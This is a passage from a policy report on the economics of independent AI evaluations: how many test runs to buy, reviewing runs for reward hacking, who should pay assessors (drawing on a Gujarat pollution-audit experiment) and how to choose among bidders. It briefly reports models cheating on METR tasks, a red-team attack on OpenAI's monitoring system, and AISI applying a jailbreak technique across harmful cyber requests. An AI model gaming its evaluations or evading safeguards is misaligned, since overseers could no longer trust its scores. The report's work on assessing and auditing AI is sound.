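The slope of the score against token use is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 is treated as nearly flat. A model that scores 40% at 50 million tokens and 43% at 100 million has a slope of about 10, so the assessor has clearly not reached the ceiling. Calculating the slope needs no extra runs if the team logged when each success occurred. A flat curve shows only that more tokens don't help with this harness.

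### Human review

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes behind it are genuine. Reviewers corrected an error in METR's time horizon for GPT-5.4, cutting it from about 13 hours to 6. More runs would only have made the original estimate look more precise, without correcting the error.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the team runs a model six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in all. It then uses language models, keyword searches and its own reading to look for reward hacking, meaning successes that exploit a flaw in the task or its scoring. Several people check the flagged runs and settle the scores. The team also checks whether the model ran short of tokens. The runs should in theory take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because software breaks and tasks need repair.

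If an automatic check flags 150 of the example's 3,000 runs and two people each spend half an hour on every flagged run, the review takes 150 hours, or about 19 staff-days, and costs about $28,000. The team also needs to know what the check missed, and the rule of three applies here too. If reviewers read 60 randomly chosen unflagged runs and find nothing wrong, up to 5% of the unflagged runs could still contain a problem. Reading 300 and finding nothing wrong would lower that limit to 1%, but would take another 150 hours with one reader per run.

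More review can't settle every dispute. METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. Research & Development World reports that the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. In a case like this, the assessor probably needs new tasks that are harder to cheat on, and spending more on runs or reviewers for the old ones would be wasteful.

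### A stopping rule

A team needs a rule for when to stop testing, preferably set before it sees any results, because otherwise it may stop as soon as the results look good. The rule should be based on the decision the tests will inform, such as whether to release the model or whether to add a safeguard first. Testing is worth paying for only while it might change that decision. If a model has already completed a network attack and the developer's policy requires extra protection for any model that can, further runs to measure the success rate more precisely add little.

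The next step is to decide how much risk of error is tolerable. Kaur defines *L* as the loss from releasing a dangerous model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Release makes sense once the odds that the model is dangerous fall to 1 to *L* or lower. If *L* is 100 and the odds start out even, the evidence has to reduce them by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean runs when the test must distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 100 from half that rate, and 92,097 when it must distinguish 1 in 10,000 from half that rate.

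This calculation ignores the price of testing. To include it, compare the cost of one more run with its value:

value of the next run = (chance that the flaw exists) × (loss if missed) × *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The last term is the chance that the next run is the first to show the flaw, after *n* clean ones. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance of a flaw that would cost $20 million if unnoticed but would be cheap to repair once found. If the flaw shows up in 1 run in 1,000, the first run is worth $2,000. The next run is worth about $100 after 3,000 clean runs and less than its $40 cost after about 3,900, so the example's 3,000 runs are slightly too few.

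| Flaw appears in 1 run in | Worthwhile runs, $20 million loss | Worthwhile runs, $200 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,900 | 6,200 |
| 10,000 | 16,100 | 39,100 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 161,000 |

A tenfold error in the estimated loss changes the recommended amount of testing by a factor of only about 1.6 for the most common flaw, but for the rarest it is the difference between running no tests and spending over $6 million. A recommendation of zero tests means that random runs are a poor way to look for the flaw, which may still be harmful. The money should go to expert attackers or better safeguards instead.

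The same comparison works for another day of elicitation or transcript reading, although the benefit is harder to quantify. To set the length of each run, the security company Irregular has proposed using cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI explains that this cost is high when the token budget is too small for most attempts to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway. The budget at which it is lowest is a sensible limit for estimating what a success would cost an attacker. An assessor that wants to know the hardest task a model can do needs a larger budget, because some successes come only late in expensive runs.

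### Catastrophic harms

One objection is that somebody has to make up the numbers. Nobody can put a credible price on the loss from a flaw that might help someone start a pandemic, and Kaur notes that the harm rates for such dangers are contested and largely unmeasured. A developer could justify almost any amount of testing, including none, by multiplying one guess by another.

A regulator or developer could set a fixed minimum, such as 3,000 independent runs for each serious behaviour. A developer in a hurry would find that harder to argue down than its own estimate. But the number is somewhat arbitrary, and a fixed token limit goes out of date as models learn to use more tokens. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which avoid part of this problem because they depend on whether extra computing still lets the model solve harder tasks. An assessor can use them to judge when a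 run is long enough, but not how many runs are needed.

Another option is to add a safety margin. If each doubling of the budget has recently added 3 percentage points and an attacker could afford eight times the tested budget, the developer could treat a score of 40% as 49%. This requires almost no extra testing, but it assumes that scores will keep rising at the same rate, and a large margin will delay some harmless models. AISI is still developing methods to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones.

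A developer can also match the test to a particular attacker. OpenAI recommends testing safeguards against the strongest credible attack within a defined budget, and warns that an excessive budget can exaggerate the danger. The attack should include the tools the attacker would build. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used OpenAI's coding agent to build a harness that applied one successful technique to every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

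The detection formula also gives an attacker's chance of success. An attacker with $10,000 could make 166 attempts at $60 each, roughly the most AISI paid for a single 50-million-token run. If 2% of attempts succeed, the attacker has a 96% chance of at least one success. An assessor that made ten attempts would see no successes about 82% of the time and might report that the attack doesn't work.

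This is probably the most useful of the replies, because people can debate an attacker's budget with some evidence, whereas the cost of a catastrophe is mostly guesswork. But the budget needs regular revision, because falling prices give the same attacker more attempts each year. An attacker's budget also doesn't help when a model causes harm without an attacker. In that case, the number of attempts that matters is the number of times people will use the model, which for a popular product is far more than any assessor can run.

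## Choosing who pays the assessor

The example evaluation costs $667,000. Under the client-pays model, the developer chooses and pays its own assessor. The money could also come from donors, a government, a fund that collects from the whole industry, insurers, or businesses that buy AI products. These payers can afford different amounts of testing, and some have more reason than others to resent unfavorable findings. Few of them can give the assessor access to the model, because the developer owns it and usually decides what outsiders may see.

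| Payer | Is there enough money? | Can the payer punish bad news? | Who controls access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes, by hiring someone else next time | The developer |
| Donors | For a few non-profits | Yes, but most have little reason to | The developer |
| Government | Depends on its budget | Yes, if the findings are politically awkward | The developer, unless a law requires access |
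| Pooled fund or levy | Yes, if the large developers contribute | Only if developers control the fund | The developer, unless the fund's rules require access |
| Insurers | Not yet | Yes, but they usually want to know | The developer, unless it needs the cover |
| Business customers | Only if many share the cost | Yes, but they usually want to know | The developer, beyond the public product |

### The Gujarat experiment

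The best evidence on changing who pays probably comes from pollution audits in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted with Gujarat's environmental regulator. The state required heavily polluting plants to file an audit every year. Each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. The auditor had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollutants, and send the report to the plant and the regulator. The regulator could fine the plant or shut it down.

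Plants that reported a payment paid an average of 24,000 rupees, about $480 at the time. Proper measurement at a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. They assigned each plant in the reformed system an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit. Engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants in the same places,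 typically about ten days later. The auditors knew about the back-checks but not when they would happen.

In the second year, the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000. Towards the end of that year, the colleges also back-checked some plants audited under the old system, so the researchers could compare how honestly auditors reported under each system.

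| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee (rupees) | 24,000 | 45,000 |
| Dust readings just under the legal limit, in audits | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the legal limit, in back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust and soot, while the back-checks found 59% of plants above it. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

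The reformed plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the cuts came almost entirely from the worst polluters. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases just above it.

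Increasing inspections alone had less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by Duflo and colleagues for a body that funds such experiments, describes a parallel trial in which government inspectors visited plants about four times a year instead of two. The inspectors cited more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. The researchers suspect that there were still too many steps between inspection and punishment.

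The experiment can't show how much the higher fee achieved by itself, because the researchers introduced it together with random assignment, central payment and back-checks, and had too few plants to test each part separately. They added the bonus later, and reported pollution at the reformed plants then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonus made auditors report more honestly. But they didn't assign the bonus at random, so something else could have changed at the same time. They also found tentative signs that, after a recent back-check, auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system.

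Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have changed much without monitoring, and their figures support this. Taking the measurements added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. The higher fee made honest work affordable, but an auditor who started taking measurements still typically earned less than before, and one who continued to invent readings would have kept the whole increase.

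The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They followed the plants for only two years, and auditors and back-checkers might have begun to collude over a longer period.

AI assessors would be harder to check in this way. Two teams that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, and a second assessor could probably repeat a capability test if the developer kept the same version of the model. The second assessor would learn much less from repeating an interview or a judgement about a company's safety culture. Random assignment also needs assessors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified for the same job, but an AI assessor who specialises in biological risks can't take over a test of hacking. Duflo and colleagues suggest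 assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, and this probably applies to AI developers.

### How developers pay now

AI developers have no common practice for who pays outside assessors. OpenAI offers to pay all of its assessors in money, API credits or both, though some decline payment. The company says that no payment depends on the results. Under that policy, a bad result can't reduce the current fee, but OpenAI can still hire a different assessor for the next model.

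Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluators that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is placing inside the company. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic said it did this because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also talking to METR and other non-profits that planned to try out parts of the arrangement at their own expense. Losing a client would hurt Accenture less than it would hurt a small non-profit, but Accenture may hope to sell the developer other services, as Arthur Andersen sold them to Enron.

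OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR model access and free tokens for trial risk assessments. It is hard to establish what Google DeepMind pays other assessors, if anything, partly because the company often doesn't name them.

Some assessors raise money from investors. Vals AI, a company that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. With that much money, an assessor can afford to turn down a client for a while. But investors eventually expect a profit, which has to come from customers, and those customers may be AI developers.

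### Donations

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, including its investigation of the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI. Its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals. It also receives support from the British institute and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes an award of about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND. Roughly $17 million of it was for METR's work.

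Donations have grown quickly. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) said that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The commitments would pay METR's staff of fewer than 50 for more than four years at the worked example's $330,000 per person per year, if none of the money went to computing.

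That is plenty for METR but not for the kind of auditing that Brundage and colleagues want. If ten developers each needed a $3 million audit every year, $71 million would last less than two and a half years. Donations may also stop as quickly as they came. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie call philanthropy unpredictable and too small to support a growing field. METR's fundraising has since weakened the claim that philanthropy is too small, but METR is the best-known assessor, and others probably can't raise as much.

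Most donors lose nothing when an assessor criticises a developer, but employees of AI companies can, since many own shares in their employer. According to a fundraising post by Elizabeth Barnes of METR, METR was once open to donations from these employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now says that the organisation can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

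Donors may have the opposite bias. People who fund an organisation that studies catastrophic risks tend to be worried about those risks, so they might lose interest if it kept reporting that models were safe. An assessor can reduce this pressure by having many donors and publishing its methods before it knows the results.

### Dependence on access

Even an assessor that refuses fees needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before release or read internal documents. As of late September 2026, METR listed 22 assessments on its website and marked 19 of them as partnerships with the companies concerned. The three without company involvement all covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose developers publish the weights.

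If a developer stopped supplying free tokens, donors could buy them for any model sold publicly, which would cost $120,000 in the worked example. Donors cannot buy access to an unreleased model, so a developer can punish an assessor it has never paid by excluding it from the next round of tests. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as small outfits that "survive on whatever access they can negotiate".

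Common Dreams quotes two experts who say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent and at its discretion. They add that no government agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate. METR could refuse payment for its work, but it had no power to investigate without OpenAI's consent.

Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account and says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. Whichever account is right, an assessor that relies on interviews will learn less if staff think candour could get them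 fired, and changing who pays the assessor won't fix that.

METR's access has improved. METR said in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that companies had given it some non-public access and computing credits but had made no formal commitments. For its Frontier Risk Report in 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them.

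Developers have also let METR back in after unwelcome findings. METR reported an unusually high rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and in October one of its employees worked with a colleague from Redwood Research for three weeks to attack OpenAI's monitoring system. This is mildly encouraging, but METR is so well known that excluding it would embarrass a developer. A developer could drop a little-known assessor without anyone noticing, and there is no public record of how many requests for access developers have refused.

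### Rules for paid assessors

Fees would let assessors hire more people, and a contract could give them a firmer right to access than a favour does. Refusing fees may seem to have little benefit if assessors depend on developers anyway. But a developer could still decide not to renew the contract. In CNBC's article, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report.

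Rules could protect assessors' independence when developers pay them. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient assessor, and they want staff to wait before moving between an assessor and a developer. Koivula and Tlaie would also make assessors rotate between companies, give them a protected way to report interference, and punish developers that retaliate.

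False reporting was common in Gujarat even though the state had several rules of this kind. Each audit team had to renew its certificate every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban a firm for an inaccurate report. But the regulator considered the audits unreliable and barely reviewed them, so dishonest auditors faced little risk of punishment.

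How large a penalty has to be depends on how often someone checks. An assessor with no scruples would report a flaw only if

chance of being caught hiding it × penalty > expected loss from reporting it

Suppose a developer is likely to commission five more engagements, each leaving the assessor $100,000 after costs, and a damaging report raises the chance of losing all that work by 30 percentage points. Reporting the damaging finding then costs the assessor $150,000 on average. If back-checks would expose a hidden finding 20% of the time, the penalty for hiding it has to be more than $750,000 to outweigh the money the assessor would expect to save.

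An assessor with three such clients would lose $1.5 million of future work if it lost its licence, which would be a sufficient penalty. An assessor with only this one client would lose $500,000, so it would still gain by keeping quiet. Real assessors also care about their reputation and the truth, but the calculation suggests that the smallest and most dependent ones need the most protection. It also helps if somebody other than the developer assigns the work, because an honest report then costs the assessor much less and a smaller penalty is enough.

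Auditors' concern for their reputation may do more to maintain audit quality in AI than it did in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors have more reason to do good work in markets with few firms, even when clients hire them directly. But they add that such markets in the United States have still failed to produce reliable reports without oversight.

For now, an assessment paid for by the developer is acceptable if someone outside the developer checks a sample of the assessor's work and can impose a real penalty. Disclosure alone is weaker, since readers learn about a conflict of interest but can't tell whether it changed the report. Nobody yet checks AI assessors systematically. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government approval and the power to withdraw accreditation.

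### Government money

Governments can afford far more testing than donors can and, unlike private payers, can legally require developers to grant access. They already fund some outside assessors, including METR, which receives money from Britain and the European Union. Public agencies can also run tests themselves.

A government that funds an assessor may not want to hear that a national champion's product is dangerous. In September 2026 President Trump praised AI executives for their "self-policing" and signalled that he didn't want to slow the industry. An assessor funded by such a government might worry about its next grant as much as one paid by a developer worries about its next contract. Multi-year grants reduce this risk, especially if scientists rather than ministers choose the recipients.

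A government can also license private assessors without funding them. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed this in the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to a Washington Examiner article supporting the bill, licensed organisations would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least twice a year, and an attorney general could ask a court to block a model they judged too dangerous. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which helped to draft the bill, argues that assessors would otherwise depend on large developers for revenue and start approving whatever they were shown. But if developers still choose and pay the assessor, licensing can prevent this only if the assessor values its licence more than any one client.

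### Insurers

Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate assessments, because they pay when something goes wrong. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of steam boilers in Germany. After a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the inspection organisations now known as TÜV. An AI insurer could similarly offer lower premiums to developers that let a credible assessor examine them, or refuse to cover those that don't.

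An insurer also has little reason to punish an assessor for bad news, at least before it sells a policy, since the news helps it set the price. After the sale its interests are less clear, and it may want the developer to fix a flaw quietly because publicity could invite claims. Insurers that compete for the same client may also accept a lenient assessment rather than lose the sale.

Hardly any insurance against catastrophic AI risks exists. According to a 2026 commentary in Fortune, insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging these risks, and independent verification would allow a market to develop. Assessors therefore can't expect insurers to fund the assessments needed to start that market. Boiler inspectors could learn from many separate explosions, but a single flaw in a popular AI model could affect customers all over the world at once, which makes the risk hard for an insurer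 to spread.

An insurer also values prevention only up to the limit of its policy. Suppose a developer has $500 million of cover against a failure that would do $100 billion of damage. If testing cuts the yearly chance of that failure from 1% to 0.8%, it saves the insurer $1 million a year on average and society as a whole $200 million. The insurer would pay for the $667,000 evaluation but not for an audit costing several million dollars.

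Whether insurers will pay for assessments depends on liability law. A developer that can't be held liable for a disaster doesn't need insurance against it, and Koivula and Tlaie accept that insurers' incentives won't work without clear liability rules. Brundage and colleagues add that governments should resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and should require AI companies that sell to the state to hold explicit cover. Until then, insurers can probably pay for tests of common, limited failures, but relying on them for tests of catastrophic failures would be unwise.

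### Business customers

Companies that use AI models also want to know about flaws, and if they paid assessors, the assessors would not have to please developers. Some evidence for this comes from credit ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one agency paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

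Getting customers to share the cost is difficult. If 100 companies split the example evaluation, each pays $6,670, but any of them can save that money by waiting for the others to publish the result. If 60 drop out, the rest pay almost $17,000 each, and more will be tempted to leave. The assessor could show its report only to subscribers, but then the public would learn nothing from it.

Customers also pay for answers to their own questions. A bank wants to know whether a model makes mistakes in loan documents, but has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Ordinary customers can give an assessor access only to the product they have bought, which may have more safeguards than the version the developer uses internally.

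A large customer could instead refuse to buy until the developer had passed an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments do this when they buy AI systems, with the strictest requirements in fields such as defence and health. That would give developers a strong reason to grant access, but the developer would probably choose and pay the assessor again. The customer can avoid this by naming the assessor in the contract.

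### A pooled fund or levy

A pooled fund comes closest to the Gujarat reform. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and that the fund choose and pay the assessors. In 2025 they estimated that this would raise about $10 million to $50 million per company. The Frontier Model Forum would help set up the fund, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. Donors could also contribute.

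Ten evaluations like the worked example would cost $6.7 million. The fund could then copy Gujarat's back-checks by hiring other assessors to repeat two of the ten. Each repeat would cost about $495,000 if it reused the tasks and human baselines, so the two would raise the total by 15%, to $7.7 million. One contribution at the low end of the range would cover that total.

Developers might still influence the fund. An assessor that offends one developer today may lose one client, but if developers controlled the fund, the assessor could lose all its work. Even without seats on the board, the largest contributors could threaten to leave. The Forum would also have to help design the fund while its own members awaited assessment. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to define who qualifies as an independent assessor and to approve a set of test methods, which could change as the technology advances.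 These rules would make favouritism harder but could slow the adoption of new tests.

A compulsory levy would stop developers from withdrawing their money when they disliked a report. It would need a law, and if it were based on capital spending on general-purpose AI, somebody would have to decide what counts. A developer that rents its computing may have little capital spending, so a levy on total computing spending, including rentals, would be fairer and harder to avoid. Small developers could be exempt unless they were building the most capable models.

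A fund or levy gives an assessor access only if its rules require developers to accept the assessor it sends and provide what the assessor needs for the work. Even a legal duty may not be enough. In Gujarat, plants that filed no audit risked closure, and plants under the reform did not have to pay the auditor's fee. Even so, about 30% of those plants filed no report in each of the two years, about the same share as under the old system.

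## Choosing an assessor when bidders compete on price

When several assessors bid for an evaluation, the price should fall. To pick the best value, the developer, government or fund buying it needs to know what each assessor would deliver, but a proposal reveals little about how well an assessor will work. Even the finished report can't list the flaws the assessor missed. Prices are easy to compare, so price may count for more than the buyer intended.

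### Running a selection

Some evidence on how to choose comes from American government audits. In the 1980s, state and local bodies that received federal money often had to hire accounting firms to check how they had spent it. GAO's *CPA Audit Quality* (1987), a report by the General Accounting Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, compared how these bodies chose their auditors with the quality of the audits they got. A panel of experts had identified four elements of a good selection:

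- The buyer considers at least two firms.
- It sends them a full description of the work.
- It judges their bids on specific technical factors.
- It signs a written agreement that holds both sides accountable.

Among bodies that did all four, 17% of the audits were unacceptable, compared with 46% among the rest, so unacceptable audits were almost three times as common among bodies that did not do all four. GAO describes this as almost tripling the chance of an acceptable audit, but that chance rose only from 54% to 83%. Some of the difference may have other causes, since a well-run city probably chooses its auditor carefully and keeps accounts that are easy to audit.

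The same steps suit an AI evaluation. The buyer first sends every bidder the same document, which states the claim to test, the model version, the access on offer, the deadline and what the report must contain. Without this document, one assessor may price 3,000 model runs and another 300, so the buyer can't compare their bids. GAO often heard that when an audit fell short of professional standards, the accountant and the client had not properly agreed on its scope beforehand.

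People who know how to test models should then score the technical proposals, preferably before they see the prices. GAO found that organizations were much more likely to run a good selection process when officials with financial expertise took part. An AI developer has staff who know how to test models, but it should keep anyone responsible for the release date off the panel. The buyer rejects bids below a minimum quality, compares the prices of the rest, and asks the likely winner how many staff-days, runs and expert hours its price includes.

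### Weighing price against quality

Buyers often give each bid one score for quality and another for price, and add them using fixed weights. A common formula for the price score is

price score = 100 × (lowest bid ÷ this bid)

Suppose Bid A is $400,000 for the example evaluation and gets 70 points for quality, while Bid B is the full $667,000 and gets 90. Bid A then scores 100 on price and Bid B scores 60.

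| Weight on quality | Bid A | Bid B | Winner | B wins at any price below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82 | 78 | A | $571,000 |
| 70% | 79 | 81 | B | $750,000 |
| 80% | 76 | 84 | B | $2 million |

The two bids tie when quality counts for two thirds of the total. A buyer could defend a quality weight of either 60% or 80%, so whoever sets the weights may in effect be choosing the winner. They should therefore fix the weights before any bids arrive.

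The last column of the table shows that, with quality weighted at 80%, B could charge almost five times as much as A and still win. The formula allows this because the price score falls more and more slowly as the price rises. A buyer who gives quality a high weight therefore also needs a maximum price.

A losing bid can also change the result. Suppose a third assessor offers a very thin evaluation for $200,000 and gets 40 points for quality. The price scores of A and B fall to 50 and 30. With quality weighted at 60%, A now scores 62, B 66 and the third assessor 64, so B wins, although A would have won without the third bid. If the buyer rejected that bid for poor quality, A would win again. The buyer can avoid this problem by scoring prices against its own cost estimate instead of the lowest bid.

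Evaluators can also leave price to decide the winner by accident, whatever the official weights are. If they are unsure which proposal is better, they may give every bid a similar quality mark. If A scores 80 for quality and B scores 84, for example, A wins by 84 to 79 overall, even though quality counts for 80% of the total.

The buyer can also put a dollar value on quality and choose the bid with the largest difference between value and price. If the quality scores were the percentage chances of finding and reporting a serious flaw, choosing B over A would raise that chance by 20 percentage points. With a 10% chance that the flaw exists and a $20 million loss if it goes unnoticed, the increase is worth $400,000, more than the $267,000 difference in price. With a $10 million loss, it is worth only $200,000, and A is the better buy. This method requires the buyer to estimate what better testing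 is worth, but the estimate depends on the same guesses as the stopping rule for test runs.

Hackenbrack and Shor (2012), in *Auditor Preference*, compare the two approaches for financial audits. When the buyer looks only at price and every firm would do the same work, the expected price depends on the number of bidders, *n*:

expected price = average cost − (*n* − 3)/(*n* + 1) × *θ*

Here *θ* is the most that any firm's cost can differ from the average. If the average cost is $600,000 and *θ* is $150,000, the expected price is $650,000 with two bidders, $550,000 with five and about $482,000 with 18. The saving is real if the cheapest firm is the most efficient, but if it is cheapest because it plans to do less, competition on price rewards the assessor that plans the least work.

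When the buyer considers value as well as price, the winner's fee depends on how much better it is than its closest rival. Hackenbrack and Shor found that audit fees for American municipalities were lower when there were more viable competitors and higher when the winner had a large lead over the next best firm. A buyer of AI evaluations may therefore save little by inviting several weak assessors to bid against one excellent one.

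### What a low bid can mean

Bid A's price is $267,000 below the worked budget. This could be because the assessor already owns suitable tasks and human baselines, or because the developer is supplying the model runs for free. If both are true, the budget falls to about $357,000, so the assessor could do everything the buyer wants for $400,000 and still make a profit.

The assessor may instead be planning less work. If it cut everything by 40%, it would make 1,800 runs instead of 3,000, and its chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs on average would fall from 95% to about 83%. Or it may have underestimated its costs. Costs are hard to predict, and when several assessors estimate them separately, the lowest bid tends to come from whoever underestimated the most. That assessor will be short of money by the middle of the work.

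The remaining possibility is that the assessor knows it will lose money and hopes to earn it back later. Accountants have argued about this practice, called lowballing, for decades.

### DeAngelo's theory of lowballing

Linda DeAngelo, whose definition of audit quality appears at the start, explained lowballing in another 1981 paper. She argued that the first audit costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the company works. A client that changes auditors also has to explain everything again. The existing auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than its costs without losing the client to a competitor.

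The worked example can show what happens next. The first engagement costs the assessor $667,000 and each repeat costs $495,000. Suppose it expects three repeats and can charge $555,000 for each, because a new assessor would have to start from the beginning. It would then make $60,000 on each repeat, or $180,000 in total. Every bidder for the first engagement can foresee this profit, so competition pushes the first fee down until the profit has gone:

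first fee = cost of the first engagement − expected later profits = $667,000 − $180,000 = $487,000

Over all four engagements, the winner receives $2,152,000, which equals its costs. The example ignores interest and counts a normal return as a cost. The low first fee therefore results from ordinary competition and doesn't require a dishonest plan.

Regulators have long worried that an auditor who starts with a loss will go easy on the client to keep its business and recover the money. DeAngelo argued that the discount itself does no such harm. Once the assessor has accepted the low fee, the $180,000 is gone whether it reports a flaw or not. The temptation to keep quiet comes from the $180,000 it still expects to earn from the client. If a government banned discounts, the assessor would receive the full $667,000 for the first engagement but would still have just as much future profit to lose.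 Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, make the same point about sunk costs against regulators who want to stop discounting.

The argument holds only if the assessor can afford the loss and does the same work anyway. A large consulting company probably can. A small non-profit that has accepted $487,000 for a $667,000 job may run out of money and cut the work short, even if it is honest.

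The prospect of future profits can also encourage good work. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats these profits as a kind of security that an auditor forfeits if clients stop trusting it. He considers it crucial that the auditor's income comes from many clients, so that no single client is worth the risk. This works only if people eventually learn about the hidden flaw, which is far from certain in AI.

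DeAngelo also assumed perfect competition. Barua and colleagues describe a later model by Chan (1999) in which auditors specialise, so they have fewer close rivals and don't necessarily offer a discount. That seems closer to the market for AI evaluations, where a biology laboratory and a team of hackers rarely compete for the same job.

An existing AI assessor's advantage may not last long either. In the example, it comes mainly from reusing tasks and baselines, which saves $172,000 per engagement. If the tasks go out of date within a year, the assessor has to build new ones and loses much of that saving. Some advantage would remain, because the developer would still have to spend time setting up a new assessor's accounts and approving its security.

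### Are first audits really cheaper?

For many years, studies of financial audits seemed to confirm that new auditors charge less. *Exploratory insights into audit fee increases* (Goddard and Schmidt, 2021) cites one that found average discounts of 4% when a company moved between two of the largest audit firms and 24% when it moved between two smaller ones. In other studies it cites, fees returned to normal by about the fourth year.

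Barua and colleagues think the discount is mostly a measurement error. Audit fees at American listed companies include reviews of the quarterly accounts. If a company changes auditors during the year, it has to disclose only what it paid the new one. Suppose a full year of work costs $100,000 and the old auditor earned $30,000 before leaving. The new auditor's $70,000 fee then looks like a 30% discount, even though neither auditor cut its price.

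Barua and colleagues surveyed 34 studies published between 2011 and 2018, 27 of which had found significant discounts in new auditors' fees, and asked the researchers how they had measured fees. Evidence of a discount was much stronger in studies that used only one auditor's fee than in those that added the old and new auditors' fees together. Barua and colleagues then examined 46,970 annual audits from 2004 to 2015, including 3,102 by a new auditor. Measured in the usual way, the new auditors' fees were lower. But when a company disclosed what it had paid both auditors, the total was higher than in a normal year, and there was no discount in the new auditor's first full year. First-year fees were also higher than normal after they corrected for the new auditor's start date.

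Companies that choose to disclose both fees may be unusual, and lowballing should occur in the year before the first full one. But each check avoids a weakness of another, and none of them found a discount on average. A higher first fee also makes sense, because a new auditor has to repeat some of its predecessor's work.

Nevertheless, when Goddard and Schmidt interviewed ten board members and two audit managers, most of the board members expected a lower fee from a new auditor. They also appeared to use rival offers to press their favourite firm to reduce its price. Only a few seemed to realise that a large discount might lead to higher fees later. After giving a discount, auditors tried to raise the fee before the next audit, or billed more than the agreed amount and blamed extra hours, unexpected findings or poor data from the client.

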